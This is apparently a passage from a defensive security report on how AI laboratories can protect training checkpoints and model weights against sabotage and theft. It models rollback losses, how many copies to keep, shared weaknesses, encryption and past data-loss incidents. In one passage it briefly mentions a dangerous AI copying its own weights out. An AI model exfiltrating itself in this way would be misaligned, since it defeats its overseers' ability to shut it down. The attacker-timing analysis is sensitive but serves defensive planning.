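The rule works well only if failures are much rarer than saves. Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster doesn't meet this condition, with 33 minutes between saves to storage and an estimated 18 minutes between failures. If the cluster had only its stored checkpoints, it would reach the next save without a failure just 16% of the time. Epoch AI's fuller formula for such cases implies that 33 minutes of progress would take about 97 minutes even if restarts were instant. The interval makes sense because the cluster handles ordinary failures by copying the state from a healthy replica. When restarts take up more time than repeated work, *SPARe* recommends a different formula, which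 finds the interval that keeps the system available for the largest share of the time.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

A failure at a random time loses half a checkpoint interval of progress on average. An attacker with perfect timing can double that to a whole interval. Wan and colleagues point out in *ByteCheckpoint* that the worst moment for a failure is just before a save finishes.

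Systems that save in the background let training continue while they move the data to storage, and if everything stops before the transfer is complete, the job has to go back to the checkpoint before it. The largest possible loss is therefore the interval plus the time the transfer takes:

$$\text{largest rollback loss} = t + u$$

where $u$ is the time from the start of a save until the whole checkpoint is safely in storage. Han and colleagues call the loss of every copy of the newest checkpoint during this window a "global miss". They consider it exceedingly rare, because the whole cluster would have to fail within a short period. That is a fair assumption for accidents. It is less safe for a deliberate attack, although the penalty in their system is only one more interval of 50 steps.

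An attacker gains little by striking just before the next checkpoint. At Epoch AI's optimal checkpoint interval for Llama 3.1, this would raise the average loss from about 2 minutes to 4. On the 504-GPU cluster, the loss would rise from 67 minutes, half the interval, to 134. *From Detection to Recovery* measured an average loss of 59 minutes over 23 runs that ended abnormally.

Young's formula minimises the average time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work after accidents, not the largest possible loss. The 504-GPU team saved a third as often as the formula prescribes, which used up less than one extra percentage point of training time but tripled the amount of work that a single well-timed stop could destroy. A project worried about sabotage could instead save more often than the formula prescribes. In the Llama example, saving every 2 minutes instead of every 4 would halve the largest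 loss and raise the share of time lost only from 2.1% to 2.6%. Repeated attacks are another reason to save more often, because they shorten the mean time between failures. If interruptions become four times as frequent, the best interval between saves is half as long.

### Falling back to older copies

If an attack destroys the newest copies, the project goes back to the next level that survives, which it usually saves less often. The table shows how much this increases the rollback loss. The average loss is for an attack at a random moment, and the largest is for one just before the next save. Both leave out $u$, the time a save takes to complete.

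| Newest copy that survives | Time between copies | Average loss | Largest loss | Where the interval comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of other machines | under 5 minutes | under 2.5 minutes | under 5 minutes | Published: ByteDance saves at every step |
| Cluster storage | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Published: about 33 minutes at Meta, and from 5 minutes to 3.3 hours elsewhere |
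| Copy at another site | 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | Assumption |
| Archived milestone | 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week | Assumption |
| None | none | about 15 days | about 29 days | Calculated below for one example |

An archived milestone is a checkpoint that a project keeps long-term, for example from the end of a stage of training. The one-day and one-week figures are assumptions, because AI laboratories do not publish how often they copy checkpoints to another site or to an archive. The true intervals could be much shorter, and some projects may have no remote copy.

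Apart from losing all copies, the largest proportional increase in the table comes from having to restore from the copy at another site instead of from cluster storage, which makes the loss 48 times as large. That figure depends on a guess about the interval between remote copies, so this interval is probably the most useful number for an analyst to find out.

Checkpoints can technically be copied more often than once a day. Sending Llama 3.1 405B's 4.86-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 65 minutes, so even a modest link could carry a dozen or more copies a day. If a copy were sent every two hours, the largest loss at this level would be about three hours of training, counting the time the transfer takes.

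The table also assumes that a project keeps older checkpoints, but systems designed for quick recovery tend to delete them. Messer and Kakurin explain that Google's software removes older checkpoints from the cluster once every machine has saved the latest one and any backup to storage is complete. When Han and colleagues measured their system's storage use for a 20-billion-parameter model, the total in the storage tier fell to 228 gigabytes after each clean-up, roughly the size of one full checkpoint. Deleting older checkpoints saves space and is sensible if the only danger is a crash. But a project that keeps only its latest checkpoint has nothing to go back to if that one contains corrupted weights.

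The 504-GPU cluster kept a much longer history of checkpoints. Its storage grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from accumulated checkpoints. The team saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each, and the added storage could hold roughly 390 of them. Deleting the newest ten would have set the run back by about a day. However, all the checkpoints were on the same storage system, so they would have offered little protection against an attacker who controlled it.

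Even for large models, a long history of checkpoints takes up a small share of the available storage. If Meta had saved and kept a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B every half hour for 54 days, the 2,592 checkpoints would have filled 12.6 petabytes, about 5% of the 240 petabytes of storage that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes. Keeping one checkpoint per day would have taken 0.26 petabytes.

### If no copy survives

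The rollback loss has a ceiling, which is the time needed to repeat the whole run. For a run of $C$ operations on $N$ chips, each with a peak speed of $P$ and used at a fraction $f$ of that speed, the time is

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times f \times P}$$

Take a run of $10^{26}$ operations on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second. Meta achieved 38% to 43% of it while training Llama 3 405B, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Then

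$$T = \frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.53 \text{ million seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

At Meta's published speed of 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU, with 90% effective training time, the 54 recorded days of the Llama 3 run come to about $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The example is three to four times as large.

The 29-day estimate leaves out interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues report 80% effective training time for their system at about this size, and at that rate the repeat would take 37 days. Messer and Kakurin give a price of $88 an hour for a cloud machine with eight such chips, so 29 days on 100,000 chips would cost about $770 million. A company that owns its chips would pay less, but it would still have to take them away from other work for a month.

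The ceiling depends heavily on the size of the cluster. The same $10^{26}$ operations would take 15 days on 200,000 chips but 179 days on 16,384, which is close to Delaney's six-month threshold for effective sabotage. Losing everything sets a project back by about as much time as it has already spent on the run, provided it has the same chips. A project three months into a run, for example, can lose about three months. A company might shorten the repeat by moving chips from its other projects.

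The calculation covers only the main stage of training. Llama 3 405B went through two further stages of pre-training. Meta first lengthened the text that the model could handle at once, in six steps and with about 800 billion tokens (pieces of words), and then reduced the learning rate to zero while training the model on high-quality data. Post-training followed, in which Meta turned the result into a useful assistant over six rounds. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual scale of post-training at hundreds of GPUs for days or weeks. That is far less computing than the main stage needs, but it adds time because it can't start until the main stage is complete. Companies that do more of their training in the later stages, for example through reinforcement learning, have more to repeat.

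Projects also save checkpoints during post-training. The finished pre-trained model is a natural milestone to archive, so an attack during post-training would have to erase that copy too to force the project to start over.

Lost data could take longer to replace than lost computation. In each of the six rounds, Meta collected new human comparisons of the model's answers and used the latest version of the model to generate new examples. The project could reuse most of these records in a second run if they survived. Otherwise, it would have to organise the human work again, which extra chips would not speed up.

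### Why a second run is quicker than the first

Repeating a run takes less time than the original project, because the team has already made the difficult decisions. Meta chose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model by first training a series of small ones, with up to $10^{22}$ operations each, which it wouldn't need to do again. Meta also changed the mixture of training data several times during the run, adding more mathematics, recent web pages and non-English text. In a second run it could make those changes at planned points, or perhaps use the better mixture from the start.

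Training code can also improve during a run, too, as it did in ByteDance's two production runs, where Wan and colleagues started with a basic version and tuned it as training continued. By the end, the chips were doing useful calculations 1.25 times as fast as at the start in one run and 1.58 times as fast in the other. If the speed rose steadily, repeating the same work at the final speed would take about 90% of the original time in the first run and 82% in the second.

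Reliability improves in the same way. If Reflection had maintained the 92.3% effective training time it reached towards the end of the Beam run throughout, the whole run would have taken 18 days instead of 22. At ByteDance, new code for training on long texts caused several failures when it was first used, and a second run could start with the corrected version.

A second attempt could go worse than the first, since training can become unstable, but Meta's experience with Llama 3 gives little reason to expect this. Meta saw few sudden jumps in the error during the initial stage of pre-training and didn't have to intervene to correct any. A repeated run would not reproduce the lost weights exactly unless the team controlled every source of randomness, but a model of about the same quality would serve the same purpose.

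These estimates assume that the team still has the training code, the settings, the prepared data and the notes on what went wrong the first time. If an attacker destroyed these along with the checkpoints, recovery would take closer to the time it took to develop the model, which can be far longer than the final run. But the code and settings are tiny compared with a checkpoint, and engineers routinely have copies on their own machines. The people who did the work also remember much of the rest.

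## Counting the copies: why stealing one is easier than destroying all

An attacker must destroy every copy of a model's weights to erase a whole training run, but needs to reach only one copy to steal them. Each extra copy therefore makes total loss less likely and theft more likely.

Suppose a project keeps $n$ copies of a model, all equally well protected, and an attacker has the same chance $p$ of reaching each one. Reaching a copy means getting enough access either to take it or to delete it. If success with one copy has no bearing on success with another, the attacker fails with all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$ and succeeds with all of them with probability $p^n$. So

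$$P(\text{theft}) = 1 - (1-p)^n \qquad P(\text{total destruction}) = p^n$$

An attacker with an independent 30% chance of succeeding against each of five copies has an 83% chance of stealing at least one and a 0.24% chance of destroying all five. The run in the previous section would take 29 days to repeat, so a 0.24% chance of losing every copy at the very end is an expected loss of 1.7 hours.

The 30% is an assumption and may be too low for the strongest attackers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect models from theft. The experts gave the most capable states a better than 80% chance of success at some steps, such as bribing or extorting an insider at a company with only basic security. Those ratings are for single steps towards a theft, so they can't be used directly as $p$. But if $p$ were 80%, an attacker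 would have a 33% chance of destroying all five copies, and the project would need 21 copies to reduce that chance to below 1%, compared with four at 30%.

In practice, some copies are easier to reach than others. The chance of total destruction is at most the chance of reaching the best-protected copy, and the chance of theft is at least the chance of reaching the worst-protected one. If an attacker has a 30% chance of reaching each of four copies, the chance of theft is 76% and the chance of total destruction is 0.81%. Adding a fifth copy on a disconnected drive that the attacker has a 2% chance of reaching lowers the risk of destruction to 0.016% and raises the risk of theft by only half a percentage point. If the fifth copy is instead on a forgotten server that the attacker has a 90% chance of reaching, the risk of theft rises to 98% and the risk of destruction falls only to 0.73%.

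In the model, stealing and deleting the weights are equally hard once the attacker has access, which isn't quite right. A thief has to move the data out, so a limit on outgoing data slows theft but not deletion. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take at most 1 gigabyte a month out of the secure environment that holds the weights. It also advises defenders to assume that a thief would settle for a compressed version with 4 bits per weight. For Llama 3.1 405B, that version is about 0.2 terabytes, a twenty-fourth of what the owner needs to resume training, but moving it out at 1 gigabyte a month would still take 17 years.

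Deletion is easier to notice than theft. An owner who sees one copy disappear can disconnect the others and make new copies from a survivor, so a failed attempt at destruction leaves little lasting damage. A theft can go unnoticed, and the owner can't reverse it. This matters when attackers try repeatedly. If they make five separate attempts, each with a 5% chance of succeeding against each of five copies, the chance of at least one theft is 72%. The chance of destroying all five copies is about one in 640,000 if the owner restores missing copies between attempts.

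### One weakness behind every copy

The tiny figures for destruction come from multiplying chances together, which is valid only if the copies are independent. Often they aren't. One administrator account may have permission to delete all of them, or the same faulty software may manage every storage system. The result is a *common-cause loss*, an example of what reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. If an attacker has a probability $q$ of finding and using such a weakness, and otherwise has to reach the copies one by one, then

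$$P(\text{total destruction}) = q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

If $q$ is 5% and each of five copies has a 30% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all of them is 5.2%, more than 20 times the figure for independent copies. The expected loss of training time at the end of the 29-day run rises from 1.7 hours to about 36 hours.

| Copies | Theft, independent copies | Total destruction, independent copies | Total destruction with a 5% shared weakness |
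|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

With three or more copies, the shared weakness accounts for most of the risk of total destruction. Going from five copies to ten lowers that risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, while keeping five copies and halving $q$ lowers it to 2.7%. Theft was already likely, so the shared weakness raises its probability only from 83% to 84%.

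Adding a copy that the weakness doesn't reach protects against total destruction far better than adding another that it does. If the project keeps its five copies and adds a separately controlled sixth that an attacker has a 10% chance of reaching, the chance of losing every copy falls from 5.2% to 0.52%. The chance that at least one is stolen rises from 84% to about 86%.

Reliability calculations for hardware can look much more reassuring, because they assume that faults are independent. Epoch AI estimates how often a cluster that keeps $M$ copies of each part of the training state in GPU memory would lose all $M$ at once. The expected number of such losses per run is

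$$F = \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{step}}} \cdot \frac{N}{M} \cdot (\lambda\, t_{\text{step}})^M$$

The first factor is the number of steps in the run. The second is the number of groups of GPUs that hold the same data, and the third is the chance that every member of a group fails during the same step. The example has 1,000 GPUs training for 60 days in 10-second steps, with each eight-GPU server failing once every 8,000 hours. For two copies,

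$$F = 518{,}400 \times 500 \times (3.47 \times 10^{-7})^2 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about one loss in 32,000 runs. Epoch AI prints one in 533. For three copies the formula gives one in 138 billion, where the article has one in 2.3 billion. Both printed figures are too pessimistic by a factor of 60, probably because someone mixed up minutes and seconds when counting the steps. The corrected figures make the article's case for memory copies stronger.

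The formula also assumes that the cluster replaces a lost copy within one step. If replacement took ten minutes, the cluster would lose both copies about once in 533 runs (coincidentally the printed figure) and all three about once in 38 million.

Even that is very rare, but the calculation leaves out fires and power cuts like those that several times stopped Reflection's whole fleet. If a power cut stopped the whole cluster in one run out of 1,000, it would still be 32 times as likely as two separate faults to erase both copies. A third copy in the same cluster would make no practical difference. A deliberate attack is more like a power cut than like separate faults, because the attacker looks for whatever the copies have in common.

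### Where the copies are

To use the model, an analyst has to count the copies and work out which ones share a weakness. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. Archives and published models are two more settings to include in the count.

The full state needed to resume training usually exists only in the training cluster's memory and in training storage, such as the shared system that held Llama 3.1 405B's checkpoints.

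Copies for research and internal use are harder to count. At the second of RAND's five security levels, a company may have several untracked copies on its own network, for example because researchers copied the weights to another server to work with them. A stray copy like this makes theft easier, but it could also help the company recover from an attack, since an attacker working from the official list of storage locations would miss it.

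The serving fleet, the machines that answer users' requests, probably holds the most copies. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight needs at least 11 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one running instance would typically take two eight-GPU servers. A fleet of 1,000 such servers would hold 500 complete sets of weights. A thief could target any one of these sets, but someone who controls the software that installs models on the fleet may be able to erase nearly all of them at once. Renting machines from several cloud providers makes the copies somewhat more independent, because an administrator at one provider has no access to the others' machines, but the company's own staff may be able to manage all of them.

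Some copies are on networks that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced a plan to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running there on a classified network, for researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to a passage that van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, quotes from Joshua Keating's Vox article about the installation (Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*).

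An attack confined to OpenAI's own systems could not have deleted that copy. But it was there for the laboratories' research, and OpenAI might have needed the government's permission to get it back.

Archives keep models that companies no longer offer. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons are unrelated to sabotage and include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

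Anthropic calls preserving model weights a small, low-cost step, which is plausible because a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up less than a terabyte. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026. The commitments don't specify how many copies the company will keep or where. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, relays the concern that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for others to take over the archive if necessary. In the probability model, an archive with a single custodian may not count as an independent copy, since the same failure could destroy it along with the custodian's other copies.

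Published weights are at the other extreme, because anyone can download them and not even the developer can recall them. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that US agencies can run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on systems cut off from unsecured networks, train them further on their own data and keep the resulting weights. NVIDIA's original models will survive almost any attack, but a customised version may exist only at the agency that made it.

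Leaking a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Even an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 independently held copies would destroy them all only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### Released models and unfinished runs

A company can have hundreds of copies of the model it sells but very few of the one it is training. The table shows where copies of each model would usually be kept. Companies differ in how they store copies, and few describe their practice publicly.

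| Place | Newest state of an unfinished run | Released model | Who controls the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training cluster | yes, until the cluster restarts | no | the developer |
| Training storage | yes | often | the developer |
| Research and internal servers | sometimes, usually only the weights | yes | the developer |
| Serving fleet | no | yes, often hundreds of copies | the developer and its cloud providers |
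| Isolated government site | no | for a few models | the government |
| Archive | no, at most an earlier milestone | for some developers | the developer |
| Public download | no | only if published | anyone |

While a training run is unfinished, the developer controls every place that holds its newest state, and the same small group of administrators probably controls them all. That state is out of date within minutes. A disconnected copy made last week preserves only the progress made by then, so newer checkpoints exist in fewer copies.

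A released model can be much harder to erase than the newest checkpoint. Suppose the newest checkpoint exists in cluster storage and at one other site. There is a 20% chance that a shared weakness exposes both copies, and otherwise an attacker has an independent 30% chance of reaching each. The attacker then has a 27% chance of destroying both. If a released model has the same two copies plus three more held by separate organisations, each with its own independent 30% chance of being reached, the chance of losing all five is 0.73%.

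So even if a released model has many copies, its unfinished successor may not be as safe. An attacker who wants to delay a project would probably target the successor, and a surviving copy of the older model would not restore the lost work. But it would let the company keep serving its customers, and could provide a starting point for further training.

### Every copy is also a target

Keeping more copies of an unfinished training run makes it harder to erase, but security specialists usually recommend keeping fewer. RAND lists extra copies with weaker protection among 38 routes to theft, and warns that a single such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. It recommends centralising the weights in a limited number of monitored systems.

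At the third security level, which should stop criminal groups and most insiders, each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make one. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

The study covers only theft, not how to keep a model available to its owner, but the probability model can be used for both. Suppose a company replaces five copies, each with a 30% chance of being compromised, with two better-protected copies at 10% each. The chance of theft drops from 83% to 19%. If the copies are independent, the chance of losing all of them rises from 0.24% to 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared weakness exposes every copy to destruction, the chance of total loss rises only from 5.2% to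 6.0%, because most of that risk comes from the shared weakness and doesn't depend on the number of copies.

If a company's copies already share a weakness, consolidating them therefore adds little to the chance that all of them are destroyed, provided it doesn't make the weakness worse. If moving everything into one central system raised $q$ to 10%, the chance of total destruction would be 10.9%.

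For some models, an owner might prefer loss to theft. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines that Anthropic has to shut down a dangerous AI in an emergency. Keeping the weights might be reckless, since an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy them out. Häggström thinks the company should then break its promise to preserve them. A reply suggests storing such models offline in isolation, the way laboratories keep smallpox. That would make both theft and accidental loss less likely, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks even a small chance of theft is too much.

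### Encryption and the keys

Encryption partly resolves the trade-off. A thief can't use an encrypted copy without the key, so the owner can spread copies more widely. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute advises developers to keep encrypted backups offline or at another site so that sabotage can't wipe out a model, and to store the keys in secure vaults or hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices built to hold keys.

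If a thief who reaches one of the five copies has only a 10% chance of also getting the key, the chance of a useful theft falls from 83% to 8.3%. But the owner can now lose the key too. If there is a 2% chance of losing it permanently, the chance of losing the model rises from 0.24% to 2.2%, even though most or all of the encrypted files may still be intact. Losing the key has the same role in the calculation as the shared weakness $q$.

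RAND's fifth and highest security level, which no company could reach when the study appeared, allows no spare key and no procedure for recovering a lost one. Anyone who could help an honest employee recover a key could also be tricked or forced into helping a thief. Losing the key therefore means losing the data for good, which is a reasonable risk for a company that fears theft above all but a dangerous one if its main worry is sabotage.

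A standard technique called *secret sharing* reduces both risks. The owner splits the key into, say, five parts, any three of which can reconstruct it. A thief needs three parts, and the owner loses the key only if three parts disappear. If an attacker independently has a 5% chance of stealing each part and a 5% chance of destroying it, the chance of the key being stolen is about 0.12%, and so is the chance of it being lost, compared with 5% each for an unsplit key. As with the copies themselves, the benefit shrinks if one person or system can reach several of the parts.

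Encryption protects backups and archives better than it protects models in use, because chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights to do their calculations. Special hardware can keep weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this hardware as an important next step, though in 2024 it was not yet ready for routine use. Chaudry notes that it is still difficult to extend this protection across the large clusters that train frontier models.

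If an owner loses every copy of a model, a thief may still have one, since destroying the owner's copies doesn't affect a stolen copy. The stolen copy helps the owner only if the thief returns it or the police recover it, and the owner would then have to check that nobody had altered it. The thief might also have taken only the weights, without the optimizer state. If the stolen copy is encrypted and the only key is gone, nobody can use it.

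## Keeping one failure from reaching every backup

None of the training records described earlier includes the loss of every checkpoint, so the evidence on shared weaknesses has to come from other organisations. A code-hosting company, a university, a pension fund and a government have each had well-documented data losses. Only the code-hosting company was attacked by an intruder, but an accident can show just as clearly what can be lost through a single account, program or building.

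### Copies under one account

Code Spaces stored source code for software developers on servers rented from Amazon. It told customers it kept duplicates in data centres on three continents and had a well-practised recovery plan. On 17 June 2014, an intruder with access to its Amazon account demanded a large fee. When staff tried to retake the account, the intruder started deleting files. Within 12 hours, the intruder had partly or completely deleted most of the company's data, backups and machine configurations, including what the company called offsite backups. The blogger Dissent (2014) reproduces the company's closing notice in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*.

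Customers could still export live copies of every project stored in the Git format and some stored in the Subversion format, although the backups of both were gone. Code Spaces closed anyway, because it could not afford the repairs and refunds and no longer expected customers to trust it.

The same account could delete the live data and the backups, so the distance between the data centres made no difference. Network Computing's *Code Spaces* argues that copies in several regions don't count as offsite if one console controls them all. The company also wrote in its closing notice that the intruder never got into the machines because they didn't have its private keys. If so, deleting the data was easier than reading it. In the previous section's probability model, the two are equally hard, so the model may understate the risk of destruction where one administrator account manages all the storage.

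In 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, had a similar problem without any attacker. It ran hundreds of virtual machines in a private section of Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff left one setting blank when they created this section in early 2023, so the system gave it a one-year term and then deleted it. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one and got no warning.

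The two official accounts differ on how the fund recovered its data, though the recovery is often credited to a copy kept with another provider. The joint statement that UniSuper published on 8 May 2024 says that the deletion removed duplicates in two geographies, and that backups with an additional provider kept data loss to a minimum. Google Cloud's account, published 16 days later, places the whole loss in a single region, where the private cloud covered two zones. It says that backups in Google's own storage service in that region survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. The backups with Google and those with the other provider may both have helped. In both accounts, the deletion removed the duplicates inside the private cloud but not the backups outside it, which by Google's account included some with the same provider in the same region.

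Capital Brief dates the start of the outage to 3 May, and members still had to wait about six days to log in again. Notebookcheck reports that UniSuper confirmed full restoration on 15 May, 12 days after the outage began.

An analyst counting a project's checkpoints should ask which of them a single deletion would remove. Copies on two storage systems in different cities may count as one if both systems belong to the same cloud subscription.

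### A backup program that deleted the originals

Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that the backup program on the university's supercomputer deleted about 34 million files between 14 and 16 December 2021. The files belonged to 14 research groups and totaled about 77 terabytes, about the size of 16 full checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B. The university could restore the files of ten groups from backup but not those of the other four, and its notice doesn't explain why.

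Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, accepted "100% responsibility", according to The Stack. In Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*, HPE explains that it updated a script that clears out old log files, but replaced it while the previous version was still running. This left some of the script's variables undefined, so it deleted the wrong files. The lost files must have been originals, although The Stack describes them as backups, because the university restored most groups' files from backup.

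A backup program has to read the original files, but it doesn't need permission to delete them. The backup program at Kyoto had that permission, so one faulty update destroyed data across a whole file system.

The program deleted only files that nobody had updated since 3 December, 11 days before the deletions began. The same mistake on a training cluster would spare the newest checkpoints and delete the older ones. Training would continue normally, and the team might not notice until it needed an old checkpoint, for example because the recent ones contained corrupted weights. Even at Kyoto, where researchers were keeping the affected files for their work, the deletions continued for 43 hours.

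The university then had to stop making backups until it could trust the program again. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* gives a restart date of 31 January 2022, more than six weeks after the incident, and advises users that they may need to copy important files to another system themselves. A training project that stopped trusting its backup software would face the same kind of gap, and any checkpoint saved during that time would exist only on the main storage.

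### One building, and 95 days of recovery

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries away from the servers. All 709 systems in the building stopped (early reports counted 647), according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the National AI Strategy Committee's plan for rebuilding the government's computing. The fire destroyed 96 of the systems, all in one room.

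The worst loss was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that 858 terabytes were lost and that the drive had 125,000 actual users. The interior ministry said G-Drive had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". Officials believed final reports had survived, since a separate system holds documents submitted for approval, but drafts and notes stored only on G-Drive were lost.

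AI laboratories could leave old checkpoints out of backups for the same reason, since the files take up a lot of space and are not needed day to day. Size is a weaker excuse for them, though, because the storage on Meta's Llama 3 cluster could have held about 280 copies of G-Drive.

TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups. Their data was much safer than G-Drive's, but the systems could not run from backups alone. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and none of those 28 was among the 96 that burned. Staff had restored 110 systems by 2 October and finished the last on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. An official at the data centre told the committee that restoring backups by hand and buying new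 equipment had taken much of the time.

Poor planning made the delay worse. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that, according to a state audit, the data centre had set no target recovery times and began with the most heavily damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. Auditors estimated the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the centre's own figure of 59.7 billion. The higher estimate includes social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

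The equivalent for a training project would be losing little progress in the rollback but taking a very long time to restart. If a digital attack left the machines working, the project would at least not have to wait for new equipment.

### Malicious software aimed at model files

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described ransomware (software that encrypts files and demands payment for the key) designed to attack AI systems. Sysdig calls the operator JADEPUFFER. The software targets about 180 file types, including model checkpoints, training datasets and the indexes that AI applications search, according to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026). Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical fine-tuned business model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats that range, but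 neither article breaks it down.

A victim can restore an encrypted model if a usable copy exists elsewhere, although Clark says such models "cannot be restored". In the same article, Clark acknowledges that restoring a backup returns the victim to the state of that backup, and recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots. A copy of a finished model made after its last change restores it completely. If the model is still in training, the victim loses the work done since the last copy. Clark warns that this can amount to weeks or months, but a company that copied its models every day would lose about a day. The rebuilding costs therefore apply to victims with very old backups or none.

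It isn't clear that JADEPUFFER destroyed any real company's models, and the server it attacked seems more likely to have been a decoy. Sysdig's first report suggests a real victim by referring to "the victim's production database server". But Clark mentions text that somebody had planted on the system, and says that the operator returned to the same server after Sysdig had published its findings. A company would normally have closed off a compromised server by then, whereas researchers have good reason to leave a decoy running. Sysdig neither calls the server a decoy nor names a victim, and ManageEngine, a software vendor, points out that Sysdig hasn't disclosed how many organisations were affected. An entry in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* treats the harm as real, but it is labelled as AI-generated and offers no evidence of its own.

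Even if the victim were real, the case would be weak evidence about a frontier laboratory. A small company may keep its model, its training data and its only backup on one server. If it fine-tuned a published model, it can download the original again and repeat only its own training. A frontier laboratory has no published original to start from, but it spreads its training state across thousands of machines and separate storage systems. The costs also differ greatly. At the cloud price used earlier for the 29-day run, $500,000 would rent 100,000 chips for about 27 minutes.

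The laboratory's weak point is more likely to be the software and accounts that manage all those machines.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table applies six common safeguards to the four documented losses. For South Korea, it considers only the files on G-Drive.

| Safeguard | Code Spaces | Kyoto University | UniSuper | G-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy under a separate account or provider | yes | yes | already had one | yes, in another building |
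| Immutable copy | yes, if it outlasted the account | yes | yes, outside the private cloud | only in another building |
| Offline copy | yes | yes | yes, as a further reserve | yes, in another building |
| Delayed deletion | yes | yes | yes, if it covered automatic deletions | no |
| Separately kept keys | no | no | no | no |
| Timed restore test | only if it excluded the main account | perhaps, for the four groups | might have shortened the outage | yes, by exposing the missing backup |

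A copy under a separate account would have helped Code Spaces most. The account needs its own administrators and login system, because one person with both passwords would be a weakness shared by both accounts. Using a second provider also protects against the first provider's mistakes, but adds a dependency. Tom's Hardware's *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data* reports that a television station lost access to 70 years of programmes when its storage vendor went out of business.

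The extra storage is cheap. The larger drawbacks are that a separate backup needs a second team of administrators and creates another place where a thief could steal the weights. Separation tends to fail gradually, as staff give themselves access to both copies for convenience. Regularly listing everyone who can delete each copy would reveal this, because the same name would appear on both lists.

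In South Korea's 2026 budget, duplicating a working system costs far more than duplicating its data. The committee lists 212 billion won for 13 systems that will run at two sites at once, or about 16.3 billion won per system. It lists 94 billion won for 121 systems whose data will be replicated so that staff can rebuild them on other servers, or about 0.8 billion won per system. The ratio of about 21 to 1 is only a rough guide because the systems aren't alike.

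Under the committee's draft targets, the cheaper arrangement should allow recovery within one to five days and lose at most a few minutes of data. That would suit a training project well. Few companies could afford an idle second cluster of 100,000 chips, but sending checkpoints to another site costs very little by comparison.

If someone deletes or corrupts a file, however, a system that mirrors every change may promptly do the same to the replica. The committee therefore treats backups as a separate task that agencies must do even if they have a recovery system.

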